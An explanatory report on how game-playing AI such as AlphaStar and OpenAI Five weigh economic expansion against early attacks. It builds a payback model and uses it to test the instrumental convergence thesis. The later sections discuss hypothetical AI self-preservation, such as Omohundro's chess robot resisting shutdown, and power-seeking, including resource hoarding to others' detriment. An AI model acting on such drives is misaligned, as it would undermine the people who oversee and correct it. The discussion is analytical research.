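# Economy expansion versus early aggression in real-time strategy game AI

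## What do expanding and rushing mean in StarCraft II and Dota 2?

A real-time strategy game is a video game in which players gather resources, build up forces and fight at the same time instead of taking turns. Players can spend resources on things that will bring in more later or on things that can fight now, so they must keep deciding how long to build before attacking. Computer programs can learn to make that decision by practice. The two best-known examples are AlphaStar, which the London laboratory DeepMind built for StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five, which the American company OpenAI built for Dota 2. The programs' behaviour is hard to understand without knowing the rules of each game, and the two games differ more than their shared genre suggests.

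### StarCraft II: workers, bases and armies

In StarCraft II, which Blizzard Entertainment released in 2010, two players usually face each other on one map, each commanding one of three fictional races: Terran, Protoss or Zerg. In *StarCraft II: A New Challenge for Reinforcement Learning*, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) break a win into four steps: accumulating resources, constructing production buildings, amassing an army and eliminating all of the opponent's buildings. This takes anywhere from a few minutes to an hour. A player with no buildings left has lost, no matter how many minerals they have saved.

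In StarCraft II, minerals pay for units and structures, and vespene gas pays for upgrades and more advanced units. Each race has a worker unit that mines minerals and carries them back to base, normally five per trip. Nebu notes in *Game Guide*, Blizzard's introduction for beginners, that only one worker can mine a patch at a time. This limits the income from one base. Nebu recommends two or three workers per mineral patch and three per gas geyser, or 22 to 30 workers for a full base. Players in the Blizzard forum thread *When did they change mining?* say that 16 workers is the efficient number for minerals, that workers 17 to 24 each add less, and that any beyond 24 add nothing. Making more workers than the patches can employ at full efficiency is called oversaturation. It can be useful because the spare workers can move to a new base as soon as it opens.

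In StarCraft II, expanding means building another main building (a Command Center, Nexus or Hatchery, depending on race) beside a fresh mineral field. This raises the player's maximum income and provides minerals after the first field runs out, but the player spends the minerals up front and earns them back gradually. In Blizzard's strategy column *Midgame Moves*, the StarCraft II veteran Ravi "feardragon" Pareek calls an expansion a sunk cost until it has yielded as many minerals as it took to build. This payback time means "roughly a minute and a half to two minutes of vulnerability". In the same column, another veteran, Jared "PiG" Krensel, advises that a player starting from an even position should have no more than eight workers more than the opponent, or sixteen at the very most. A player with that lead can survive an attack because the defender's reinforcements arrive sooner and the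 defender chooses where to fight. These are experts' rules of thumb, and nobody in the column measured them.

Players see only the parts of the map near their own units, and "fog of war" covers the rest. A player therefore can't check the opponent's worker count directly, and has to send a unit to look, or "scout," to find out whether an attack is coming.

The numbers also depend on the version of the game. From 2015 until spring 2026, each player began with twelve workers. Blizzard's *StarCraft II 5.0.16 Patch Notes* list a cut to eight and an increase in the price of a Hatchery from 275 to 300 minerals. That summer, PCGamesN reported, Blizzard cut the price of a Command Center from 400 minerals to 300, which made expanding cheaper for Terran players. On 1 October, Kicevski (2026) reported in *Most of StarCraft II's 2026 Balance Overhaul Is Being Reversed* that a test version undid most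 of the overhaul, and that Blizzard planned to bring it to the live game after a few days of bug testing. AlphaStar played in 2018 and 2019, under the twelve-worker rules, so its openings were suited to that economy and would not automatically carry over to a game that starts with eight.

### Greedy, safe and rushing openings

An opening is the order in which a player buys things in the first few minutes. The choice between workers and soldiers is clearest for the Zerg, because both hatch from the same larvae. For 50 minerals, a larva can become either one drone, the Zerg worker, or two Zerglings, which are small, fast and cheap fighters. Zerglings also require a building called the Spawning Pool.

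A greedy Zerg player builds a second Hatchery, and even a third, before the Spawning Pool, and turns nearly every larva into a drone. The player has no army for the first few minutes. If the opponent doesn't attack, the player will soon be far richer.

A safe player builds one extra Hatchery, then the Spawning Pool, then a few Zerglings and perhaps a Spine Crawler, a fixed defensive structure. The player spends the remaining resources on drones. Income grows more slowly, but a small early attack will probably fail.

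A rush is an attack that lands before the opponent's investments pay off. A rushing Zerg player builds the Spawning Pool as soon as they have the minerals, stays on one base, and sends the first Zerglings straight across the map. If the Zerglings reach the opponent's workers, the game may end within minutes. If the defender holds, the attacker is left with few Drones and no second base, and tends to lose slowly. Players call the riskiest rushes "cheese", particularly when they depend on concealment. In a cannon rush, for example, a Protoss player secretly builds Photon Cannons, which are normally defensive turrets, beside the enemy base. Cheese usually fails against an opponent who sees it coming.

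So greedy play tends to gain on safe play, safe play tends to survive a rush, and a rush punishes greedy play. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (January 2019), which announced the program, listed the lack of a single best strategy, as in rock-paper-scissors, among the reasons StarCraft is hard for AI.

Economy and aggression overlap more than these three openings suggest. Nebu advises players to raid the enemy's mineral workers, since workers that are dead or fleeing aren't mining. Pareek suggests harassing the opponent to cover one's own expansion. A player who sends a few units to kill workers while building a second base is attacking early for economic reasons, so a simple count of early attacks would misclassify that player.

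### Dota 2: heroes, gold and the Ancient

In Dota 2, which Valve released in 2013, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each base contains a large structure called the Ancient, and a team wins by destroying the other team's Ancient. Each player controls one character, called a hero, for the whole match. Computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march from each base towards the other along three paths called lanes, and each side has towers guarding the lanes. As in StarCraft II, each team sees only what lies near its own units and buildings.

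Heroes begin weak and grow stronger by gaining experience and gold. Experience raises a hero's level, which unlocks or strengthens its abilities, and gold buys items that make it tougher or more dangerous. The steadiest source of both is killing creeps, which players call farming. Only the hero who lands the final blow on a creep collects the gold for it. A hero who dies loses some gold and must wait before returning to the game.

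Dota 2 has no bases to expand and no workers to build, so the nearest counterpart to expanding is farming, and the nearest counterpart to rushing is grouping several heroes early to force fights and destroy towers. A StarCraft II player mainly divides minerals between workers and combat units, while a Dota 2 team mainly divides its heroes' time, because a hero who joins a group fight cannot kill creeps at the same time.

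Destroying a tower or killing an enemy hero in Dota 2 earns gold, so a successful attack is itself a source of income, whereas Zerglings that kill a dozen drones in StarCraft II earn no minerals. Dota 2 players can also quickly turn gold into fighting strength, while a StarCraft II worker is almost useless in a fight and earns back its cost only gradually. Early fighting in Dota 2 is therefore weaker evidence that a player is neglecting growth than an early rush is in StarCraft II.

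### How a program learns to play

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five both relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards actions that earned more. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) define the program's policy, its rule for acting, as a function that takes everything the program has observed so far and gives a probability for each action it could take next. OpenAI Five's policy was a neural network with about 159 million adjustable numbers.

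What an agent learns depends on its reward. Vinyals and colleagues describe two rewards for StarCraft II. The sparse reward is given only at the end of the game and is 1 for a win, 0 for a tie, and −1 for a loss. The shaped reward follows the score on Blizzard's victory screen, which adds up unspent resources, completed upgrades, and surviving units and buildings. Mining more raises this score whether or not the player wins, so an agent trained on it would mine for the reward, and its mining would not be evidence that building an economy helps it win.

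Timing matters as well. The discount factor, written γ, is a number slightly below 1 that shrinks a reward once for every step of delay. Berner and colleagues convert it into a horizon, the stretch of game time over which future rewards still count:

H = T / (1 − γ)

T is the game time per step, which is 0.133 seconds for OpenAI Five. With γ = 0.9993, the horizon is about three minutes. A reward three minutes away is discounted to a little under 40% of its value, and a win ten minutes away to about 4%. A game of Dota 2 lasts around 45 minutes, or some 20,000 steps, so an agent with this γ gets almost no direct signal from the final result when it makes its early choices.

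Neither program could have found enough human opponents to learn from, so both used self-play, in which an agent trains against current or past copies of itself. The opponent improves as fast as the learner does, but training can go in circles. DeepMind's second post, *AlphaStar* (October 2019), illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors, where an agent that favours rock is replaced by one that plays paper, then one that plays scissors, then one that plays rock again. Mixing in older copies as opponents helps, but DeepMind found that this was not enough for StarCraft II.

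Researchers track progress with rating scales, including Elo, MMR and TrueSkill. Elo, the oldest of the three, comes from chess and predicts results from the difference in points between players. A player 200 points ahead should score about 76%, and a player 400 points ahead about 91%. MMR, or Match Making Rating, is the approximate measure of skill on Blizzard's online ladder for StarCraft II. OpenAI used TrueSkill, on a scale where an agent acting at random is rated 0 and a gap of about 8.3 points means that the stronger side wins roughly 80% of games, equivalent to a gap of about 240 Elo points. All three scales rank players on a single line from weak to strong, but in games where some strategies counter others as in rock-paper-scissors, a highly rated player can still lose repeatedly to one particular strategy.

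### AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and the question

AlphaStar beat the professional player Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0. It then beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the ten strongest Protoss players in the world, 5–0 in December 2018. By October 2019, a later version playing anonymously on Blizzard's online service ranked above 99.8% of active players and was in Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races.

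OpenAI Five trained from June 2018 to April 2019, and on 13 April it beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, 2–0. Later that month, it played 7,257 games against the public over four days and won 99.4% of them.

Some of the conditions behind these results affect strategy. In the December matches, AlphaStar played only Protoss against Protoss, on one map, and could see every visible unit without moving a camera. The October version had to use a camera and had tighter limits on how fast it could act. OpenAI Five supported 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes, and a hand-written script chose the order in which heroes bought items, so the agent decided how to collect gold but mostly not how to spend it. In 3,140 of its 7,215 public wins, the human side abandoned the match. Without those games, its win rate is still 99.0%, but 29 teams beat it, some more than once.

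The question is whether agents trained to win put their economy first, attack first, or mix the two, and why. It also interests people outside gaming because of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals will tend to gather resources, since resources are useful for almost any goal. A game in which an early rush can win before investment in the economy brings any benefit is a reasonable place to look for exceptions. The existing evidence is hard to interpret because neither AlphaStar nor OpenAI Five learned from winning alone. AlphaStar started by imitating human games, and OpenAI Five received part of its reward for collecting resources.

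## When does it pay to invest before attacking?

Unlike a soldier, a worker eventually mines back the minerals spent on it. How much a player should invest therefore depends mostly on how long it will be before the decisive fight. A small model illustrates this numerically. It is original to this report, not a published result, and is much cruder than the game.

### The last worker worth buying

Suppose the decisive fight comes at time T, and the player who has spent more minerals on an army by then wins it. A worker costs c minerals, takes time b to build and then mines r minerals a minute. If a player starts a worker at time t, it mines for T − t − b before the fight, so it changes the minerals available for the army by

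r(T − t − b) − c

This amount falls as t gets later, and it reaches zero at

t* = T − b − c/r

Before t*, buying a worker makes the army at time T bigger. After t*, it makes the army smaller.

Altered Gamer's *Starcraft 2 Probe Guide* lists the price of a Probe, the Protoss worker, as 50 minerals and its build time as 17 seconds. The guide uses the game's older clock, which ran 1.4 times as fast as a real one, so the build takes about 12 real seconds. With no more than two workers per mineral patch, each worker mines about 42 minerals per minute on the older clock, or 59 per real minute. Blizzard's *StarCraft II 5.0.16 PTR Patch Notes*, the test notes for the 2026 overhaul, list changes to the number of starting workers and the size of mineral patches but none to a worker's price or build time, so the same figures apply to AlphaStar's matches and to 2026.

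In real time, a Probe takes 12 seconds to build and 51 seconds to mine back its 50 minerals, so its payback time is 63 seconds. If the decisive fight comes at 3:00, the last worker worth buying is the one started at 1:57. If the fight comes at 10:00, it is the one started at 8:57. The formula doesn't include the number of starting workers, so the cut from twelve to eight did not change t* for any given T.

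Supply and oversaturation both lengthen the payback time. A worker uses one unit of supply, the game's cap on how many units a player can have at once, and players raise that cap by building 100-mineral structures that provide eight units each. Including this raises the price of a worker to about 62 minerals and the payback time to about 76 seconds. Workers beyond the first sixteen at a base also earn less. The forum analysis *In depth mining analysis the magic number 8* gives the percentage that each extra worker adds to a base's income, which implies that workers 17 to 20 each earn about 83% as much as an average worker among the first sixteen, and workers 21 to 24 about 47%. At a price of 50 minerals, without the supply correction, the payback time is about 74 seconds for the 17th worker and two minutes for the 21st.

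Experienced players teach a simpler rule, "Never stop making workers." The forum guide *Seizing every edge P T economy management* gives this advice and warns that a player whose main building pauses falls behind by the length of the pause. The model supports the rule for most of a game. A Nexus trains one Probe at a time, about five a minute, so a player who skips a Probe early on can't make up for it later by buying several at once. The rule is wrong in the last minute before a decisive fight, but players seldom know they are in that minute.

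### The price of a new base

A new base costs more and takes longer to pay back. Let K be the price of the main building, B its build time, n the number of workers who will mine there, and d the average delay between the opening of the base and the moment a worker starts mining at it. The latest time at which ordering the base still pays is

u* = T − B − d − (K + nc)/(nr)

A Nexus costs 400 minerals and takes about 71 seconds to build. Sixteen Probes cost another 800, for a total of 1,200. The old Nexus can train about six Probes while the new one is going up, and after that each Nexus trains one every 12 seconds, so the average Probe begins mining at the new base about 23 seconds after it opens. Sixteen Probes mine 941 minerals a minute, so they take a little over 76 seconds to return the 1,200. The total payback time is about 2 minutes 50 seconds, or some nine seconds less if the calculation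 includes what the first six Probes mine at the old base while they wait.

This is longer than the minute and a half to two minutes that Ravi Pareek gave in Blizzard's strategy column, but his range fits a player who has already paid for the workers. If only the price of the Nexus counts, and sixteen existing Probes move over as soon as it opens, the payback time is 97 seconds.

The table applies the model to three possible fights. The last column shows how many more or fewer minerals a player has for the army when the fight starts if they order a second Nexus at 1:20 and keep training Probes to fill it.

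| Decisive fight | Last worker that pays | Last new base that pays | Effect of a base ordered at 1:20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:00 | 1:57 | 0:10 | about −790 minerals |
| 5:00 | 3:57 | 2:10 | about +780 minerals |
| 10:00 | 8:57 | 7:10 | about +5,500 minerals |

A player would have to buy a second base, or Nexus, ten seconds into the game for it to pay for itself before a fight at 3:00, and nobody can afford one that early. A Nexus that leaves a player nearly eight Zealots (basic Protoss soldiers, 100 minerals each) short at 3:00 puts that player about eight Zealots ahead at 5:00.

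A new base raises income only when there are enough workers to use it. The forum essay *In response to David Kim re SC2 economy*, which players addressed to a Blizzard designer, compares a player on two bases with a player on four. With 32 workers each, they earn the same. With 48 workers each, the player on four bases earns 18% more, and would need 96 workers to earn twice as much as the other player. A player who expands far ahead of their worker count therefore spends minerals without adding income for some time.

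In the model, the price of the main building has little effect on payback time. Cutting the Command Center's price by 100 minerals shortens the payback time by only six seconds, because most of that time comes from the build time and the cost of the workers. PCGamesN's *A new Starcraft 2 patch continues taking wild swings at the meta* (2026) nonetheless judged that the cheaper Command Center made an immediate extra base too good to pass up. The cut probably helps more by leaving 100 minerals for defence when the player is weakest.

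In a long game, players must expand just to maintain their income. Under the older rules, a base held 10,800 minerals, and half of its eight patches held only 900 each. Two workers empty a small patch in under eight minutes, and once all four are gone, a player on one base has half as many patches to mine. The 2026 overhaul raised the small patches to 1,200 minerals, which last a little over ten minutes. Kicevski noted that Blizzard's announcement of the rollback left unclear whether the new patch sizes would stay.

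### How a rush works, and what delays it

A rushing player moves T earlier than the opponent's payback. The attacker also gives up income, but in exchange gets the 790-mineral advantage in the table, because the opponent has paid for a base that hasn't yet returned anything.

The attacker also has the advantage of knowing when the fight will come, so they can stop making workers at the right moment, while the defender has to guess. If both players knew T, both would stop at about the same time, and the defender would usually hold. This is why the riskiest rushes depend on concealment. No single t* is best against every opponent, since an opponent can always choose a different T.

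The defender has several advantages, and the simplest is distance. Soldiers must cross the map, so nothing the attacker buys after the army leaves can arrive by the start of the fight. If the walk takes 40 seconds, a defender with sixteen workers mines about 630 minerals in that time. If the defender already has the buildings to turn those minerals into soldiers, they make up four-fifths of the shortfall from the early Nexus. In the model, the defender can keep buying workers for 40 seconds longer than the attacker.

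Attackers therefore try to shorten the walk. The forum guide *SC2 Protoss analysis the probe* describes how a Probe can build outside its own base, for example a "proxy" Gateway, which trains soldiers close to the enemy, or the Photon Cannons of a cannon rush. A proxy Gateway removes most of the defender's 40 seconds, but the attacker loses a worker's mining time and risks the opponent finding and destroying the building.

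Defensive structures give more protection per mineral than soldiers do, but only near the base. In Blizzard's *StarCraft II 4.0 Patch Notes*, the Shield Battery costs 75 minerals, takes 28.6 seconds to build and starts with 100 energy. Each point of energy restores three points of a friendly unit's shields, so a new battery can restore 300 points, as much as the combined health and shields of two Zealots, which would cost 200 minerals. The battery can't attack and only reaches units within a short range, so it is useful for surviving until an investment pays off but nearly useless for winning right away.

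Scouting, by contrast, delays nothing by itself and gives the defender an estimate of T. A Probe that leaves the mineral line for two minutes forgoes about 120 minerals of mining, plus another 50 if the enemy kills it. Even the combined loss of about 170 is much smaller than a shortfall of 790. The attacker gains from scouting too. Liquipedia's *Terran Counter to 14 Nexus*, a guide to the first StarCraft, explains how to punish a Protoss player who takes a very early second base, which a scout can identify by a Nexus starting at the nearest expansion site.

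### What the model leaves out

In the model, minerals become soldiers instantly. But zealots took 27 seconds to train before the 2026 overhaul, so minerals mined in the last 27 seconds before a fight can't become zealots in time. This moves t* 27 seconds earlier, from 1:57 to 1:30 for a fight at 3:00.

Production buildings also limit how fast a player can build an army. One Gateway running continuously turns about 220 minerals a minute into Zealots, so a player with sixteen workers needs more than four Gateways to spend the full income. Each Gateway costs 150 minerals and takes time to build. A player who invests in workers until t* and only then builds Gateways will enter the fight with many unspent minerals and a small army. In practice, the switch from economy to army is therefore gradual, and production buildings have to come before soldiers.

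In the model, an attack is also all or nothing, and workers never die. In practice, a raid can be worthwhile without winning the game. Replacing ten dead Probes costs 500 minerals and takes one Nexus about two minutes, during which the missing workers would have mined about 650 minerals. A raid that kills ten Probes therefore costs the opponent about 1,150 minerals, so it is worthwhile if the raiding party cost less than that, even if every unit in it dies.

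The biggest omission is hidden information. A player who doesn't know T must buy some protection early, and if no attack comes, that money is wasted. Amos-Binks and Weber (2023), in *Risk Management*, measured this spending in programs that play the first StarCraft. They took 11,695 replays from a 2020 tournament in which thirteen programs played about 150 games against each opponent, and recorded both sides' units every 30 seconds. For flying and cloaked units, which both need special counters, they compared each program's spending on those counters with its spending in games where the threat never appeared. The comparison matters because some programs build anti-air defences at a fixed time, whatever the opponent does.

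Nearly all the programs spent more on counters after seeing the threat, which one program's developer called "panic buying". The average program also spent more before seeing it. Spending on protection in advance is therefore normal, and the model has no term for it. The study provides little evidence about rushes, though, because Amos-Binks and Weber dropped the first four minutes of every game.

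### What build-order research finds

A build order is a planned sequence of purchases, and researchers can search for good ones by computer. *StarCraft II Build Order Optimization using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Elnabarawy, Arroyo and Wunsch, 2020) uses BuildMarines, a small DeepMind practice game in which the player has a fixed time to produce as many Marines (basic Terran soldiers) as possible. There is no opponent, and the end time is known in advance, as in the model.

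At each step, the program could train a worker, build a supply structure, build a Barracks (which trains Marines), train a Marine or do nothing. It chose by Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly tries a possible move, plays out the rest of the game at random, and favours the moves that led to good results. With one trial per step, the program made no Marines. With two, it made 84, and with three to ten, it made between 90 and 94, about as many as a novice human. Making more than 100 took at least ten times as much searching.

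Elnabarawy and colleagues don't report when their program stopped making workers, so their experiment can't be used to test t*. One possible reason the problem is hard for this kind of search, consistent with the scores, is that an extra worker helps only if the player later spends the extra minerals well, and random play rarely spends them well. The search therefore probably undervalues investment. A program can also undervalue it if its training discounts distant rewards.

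Other designers have written the switch from economy to army by hand. In *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025), a prompt for a language model playing StarCraft II includes the instruction that the enemy will attack at 3:00, so mass production of soldiers must begin by 2:30. It also caps the number of Probes at what the bases can use. By the payback model's arithmetic, 2:30 is late, because a Probe begun after 1:30 can't earn back its minerals in time for them to be spent on Zealots before that attack. The rule looks like a rough guess, and the prompt recommends Marauders to this Protoss player, though only Terran players can build them.

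A prompt in *Hierarchical Expert Prompt for Large-Language-Model* (2025) puts the fight much later. It calls for a third base after 32 workers, a fourth after 48 and a fifth after 64. It forbids any attack until the army uses at least 110 supply and the player's total is at least 190, out of a maximum of 200. With T that late, nearly every worker and base pays for itself unless the opponent attacks first.

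## What does instrumental convergence predict for an agent trained to win?

A StarCraft player has a reason to mine before fighting if the fight comes late enough for the investment to pay back. Instrumental convergence extends that reasoning to agents with almost any goal. But the thesis has several versions, and a game in which an agent trained to win mines a lot may support one version and have no bearing on another.

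### From a chess robot to a general thesis

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain "drives", tendencies that appear unless explicitly counteracted. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) makes the case with a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so if chess is its only goal, it will try to prevent that. It will also try to get more space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal, and its goal gives it no reason to care whom it hurts.

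In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), the chess robot needs computing power for its algorithms and money for chess books and tutors, all of which lie outside the game. In StarCraft II, gathering resources is part of the game. AlphaStar could mine minerals, but it had no action that would get it more processors, so its games are evidence only about resources inside the game.

Omohundro later condensed the argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), writing that an agent that aims to play good chess should try to get more resources if having more helps it play better. That condition matters in StarCraft II, where 400 minerals spent on a Nexus do not help in a fight at 3:00.

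*The Superintelligent Will* (2012), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gave the instrumental convergence thesis its name and usual wording. Some means are convergent because they raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. A final goal is one that the agent has for its own sake. Bostrom paired this thesis with the orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If both are true, people can predict some of what a machine will do while knowing very little about its final goals.

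Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. Filing tax returns helps most people with many of their goals, but nobody has a drive to file them. Bostrom also thought that instrumental convergence predicts an agent's behavior better when the agent is more intelligent, since a smarter agent is more likely to notice that a means is useful. Similarly, a half-trained game agent that never expands may not yet have learned to use a second base, so its games are weak evidence about whether expanding helps an agent win.

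### Power as what an agent could attain

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, always knows which one it is in, and receives a reward in each, set by a reward function. The agent follows an optimal policy, meaning no other way of acting would earn more reward.

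They define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\*(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward an agent can collect from state s onwards, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over reward functions. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

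Suppose each state gives a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever gets an average of 1/2 per step. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the better one, which averages 2/3. If the agent can go straight to any of k states and stay there, the average is k/(k + 1). The second option adds 1/6 to the agent's power, while the tenth adds only 1/110. In this simple case, more options always help the agent, but each additional one soon adds very little.

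The main proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose the right-hand path at a fork leads to a copy of everything on the left, plus something extra. Any reward function that favours left can then be turned into one that favours right by swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their counterparts on the right. So among all the ways of assigning a given set of rewards to the states, at least as many favour right as favour left. This is what Turner and colleagues mean when they write that an action is optimal for "most" reward functions.

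Turner and colleagues' strongest results concern γ = 1, where the agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time. Only where the agent ends up affects that average, and for most reward functions it ends up in the larger set of final states. Their Pac-Man example keeps the rules of movement, discards the usual score, and treats "game over" as a state the player can never leave. Dying leads to that one state, while staying alive leaves thousands of other places to end up, so for most reward functions the best policy avoids the ghosts.

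Turner and colleagues conjecture from these results that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They did not prove this and write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power takes power away from others. They also give an example environment where going to the more powerful states is a detour for most reward functions. An early Nexus is a detour in the same sense for a player who can win at 3:00.

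Turner and colleagues also mention turnpike theory, a branch of economics that may match StarCraft more closely than their own theorems do. It studies the best way to build up an economy over a fixed period. If the period is long enough, plans with very different targets spend most of their time near the same path of fast growth and leave it for their own targets only near the end, as drivers going to different towns share a motorway. If the period is short, moving to that path isn't worthwhile. The payback model has the same structure, with t\* as the time to leave the fast-growth path.

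### How close AlphaStar comes to the conjecture

DeepMind did not discount the result of AlphaStar's games (γ = 1). If we treat a finished game as a state that gives a reward of 1 or −1 at every step forever, AlphaStar's objective is the same as average reward, which is the objective used in the strongest theorems on instrumental convergence.

Suppose a rush wins 55% of games and ends them at 5:00, while an economic plan wins 60% and ends them at 15:00. If a win gives a reward of 1 and a loss gives −1, the rush has an expected reward of 0.10 and the economic plan 0.20, so an undiscounted agent should prefer the economic plan. With OpenAI Five's horizon of about three minutes, discounting over the ten extra minutes reduces the economic plan's value by about 96%. Even a plan certain to win at 15:00 would then be worth less than half as much as the rush.

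Without a discount, the agent has one less reason to hurry, but it should still gather resources only if that makes it more likely to win. If the rush won 60% of games and the economic plan won 55%, the undiscounted agent should rush.

AlphaStar also differs from the agents in the theorems because it could see only part of the map and its policy was very good but not optimal. An opponent that always played the same way could be treated as part of the environment, but in self-play the opponents kept changing. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) relaxed the assumptions of full observability and optimality. They studied decision-makers ranging from optimal to random, including some that learn from experience, and found that many are "retargetable", meaning roughly that the same procedure can serve different goals. This brings the theory closer to a trained agent that sees only part of its environment,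 but it doesn't prove the conjecture about taking resources from rivals.

### Three predictions and what would refute them

The weak prediction is that an agent trained to win will invest some resources in growth. An agent would refute this if it spent every mineral on soldiers from the first second, kept doing so after long training, and won at least as often as agents that make workers. The game's prices alone make this unlikely, since early workers pay for themselves even before an attack at 3:00. Seeing an agent invest in growth is therefore weak evidence for instrumental convergence, because anyone who knew what a Probe costs and earns would have expected it.

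The strong prediction is that an agent trained to win will expand its economy before attacking in most games. A reasonable test counts a game as growth-first if the agent finishes a second base before it sends an army meant to end the game, so a raid on workers doesn't count as a rush. A fully trained agent that rushed in more than half its games against equally strong opponents would refute the strong prediction but not Omohundro's conditional claim, since the agent might be rushing because extra minerals would arrive too late to help. The prediction is harder to test in Dota 2, where fighting also earns income.

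The surplus prediction is that an agent trained to win will gather more than it needs to win. This prediction is the closest to the main worry about powerful AI, that a machine will keep acquiring things long after they are useful for its task. Huge unspent reserves at the end of a game would be a sign of surplus, but researchers could test for it more directly by saving a game when the agent starts another base and playing it out many times from there. The agent would build the base in half of the continuations and attack at once in the other half. If it won equally often both ways, the base was surplus. The prediction would fail if the base raised the agent's chance of winning, or if the agent usually attacked as soon as it could safely win.

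Even if an agent gathers more than it needs to win, there are two possible explanations other than a real tendency to gather. First, an agent that can't see the opponent's army may sensibly prepare for a larger one than it turns out to face, so researchers should judge its base by the chance of winning given what the agent had seen. Second, with γ = 1, a win at 20:00 is worth as much as a win at 12:00, so training gives the agent no reason to stop mining once it is sure to win. An agent that is indifferent to when it wins would probably waste time in other ways too, such as leaving its army idle, while an agent with a real tendency to gather would waste time mainly on mining.

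### One goal in one game

Instrumental convergence is a claim about agents with many different goals, and AlphaStar was trained to pursue essentially one. If it mines, that shows minerals help a player win StarCraft II, because its designers built the game that way. It doesn't show that agents with other goals would mine too.

In an online forum exchange, one person asked for examples of instrumental convergence, and another suggested picking any game with a currency and checking whether agents trained on it acquire that currency. They thought AlphaStar would certainly qualify. The first person replied that taking over the world is the intended way to win the strategy game Civilization IV, so an AI that does it isn't doing anything wrong. They were hoping for a case where the correct solution stops short of taking everything, such as an AI that is asked to duplicate a strawberry and takes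 over the world to do it. The second person answered that a theory should pass its unsurprising tests first, and that resource acquisition is a standard example of the thesis.

The two were mostly arguing about different predictions. AlphaStar's mining is a fair example of the weak prediction, even though it is unsurprising. The person asking wanted evidence for the surplus prediction, and for harm to others as a side effect. StarCraft II can't show that gathering resources tends to cause harm as a side effect, because a player wins by destroying everything the opponent has built, which makes harm to the opponent the goal.

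A third participant guessed, without experimental evidence, that two StarCraft agents rewarded only for gathering resources would learn to fight for control of the map. Fighting would then be a convergent means to the goal of gathering.

### A win ends the game

Turner and colleagues' results depend on the agent having further states to reach. Winning in StarCraft II ends the game, after which spare minerals and extra bases are worthless. Most of the reward functions in the Pac-Man example favor avoiding "game over", whereas an agent trained to win tries to reach one particular kind of "game over", a victory.

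Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or improving its own mind would only delay the milk, so it would be irrational for this agent to do either.

The case is an imperfect fit for StarCraft II. Gallow's agent is in a hurry because "as soon as possible" is part of its goal. A discount factor well below 1 creates the same hurry, but AlphaStar's reward for the game's result did not. In StarCraft II, delay can hurt an agent because its opponent is mining too, so waiting helps whichever player's economy is growing faster and hurts the other. Keeping options open also remains useful until the game is decided. An agent that doesn't know whether it will face flying units benefits from having enough money for either kind of defence, even though it will have no use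 for the money after the game.

So the fact that the game ends is a good objection to the surplus prediction but a poor one to the other two. It means that gathering becomes useless after some point, but it doesn't determine how early that point comes.

### Does useful mean pursued?

Bostrom's wording moves from the claim that resources would help an agent to the claim that the agent will probably pursue them. Gallow and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, both object to that step. Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help most people achieve many of their aims, yet most don't try to become one because the attempt takes years and will probably fail. Thorstad gives the example of robbing a bank, which Thorstad wouldn't do even with no risk of getting caught. The money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad also cares about fairness,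 other people's welfare and the law.

Only the billionaire example applies to AlphaStar, since expanding also takes time and may fail. AlphaStar's reward for the result gave no weight to fairness or the opponent's welfare, the kind of concerns that hold Thorstad back. Whether an agent trained to win pursues growth therefore depends on cost, delay and risk, which the payback model is meant to measure.

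Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the instrumental convergence thesis. He counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes, and asks what an agent with randomly drawn goals would choose. If one position lets the agent do everything another does, and also improve on each of those prospects, an agent with almost any goals will choose it and even accept a small risk to reach it. An all-purpose resource such as money can come close to this, as would free minerals in a real-time strategy game.

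A new base makes a player weaker in an early fight and stronger in a later one, so expanding and not expanding each make some things possible that the other rules out. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can settle every such case, because the answer depends on the agent's goals.

One version of the proof compares two positions that confer different kinds of power over ten possible outcomes. The first lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 25%, leaving the other nine at about 8% each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers the first position, because it can avoid that outcome for certain. An agent that cares about reaching only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 25% chance of that outcome instead of 11%.

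Tarsney thinks the instrumental convergence thesis is more informative when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. A StarCraft II player with five bases facing an opponent with one is in roughly that position, but by then the game is almost over. Tarsney expects the thesis to predict much less when seeking more power is risky and closes off other choices, as it does between evenly matched players. The opening is a choice of this sort, so general reasoning about power can't show that expanding comes first.

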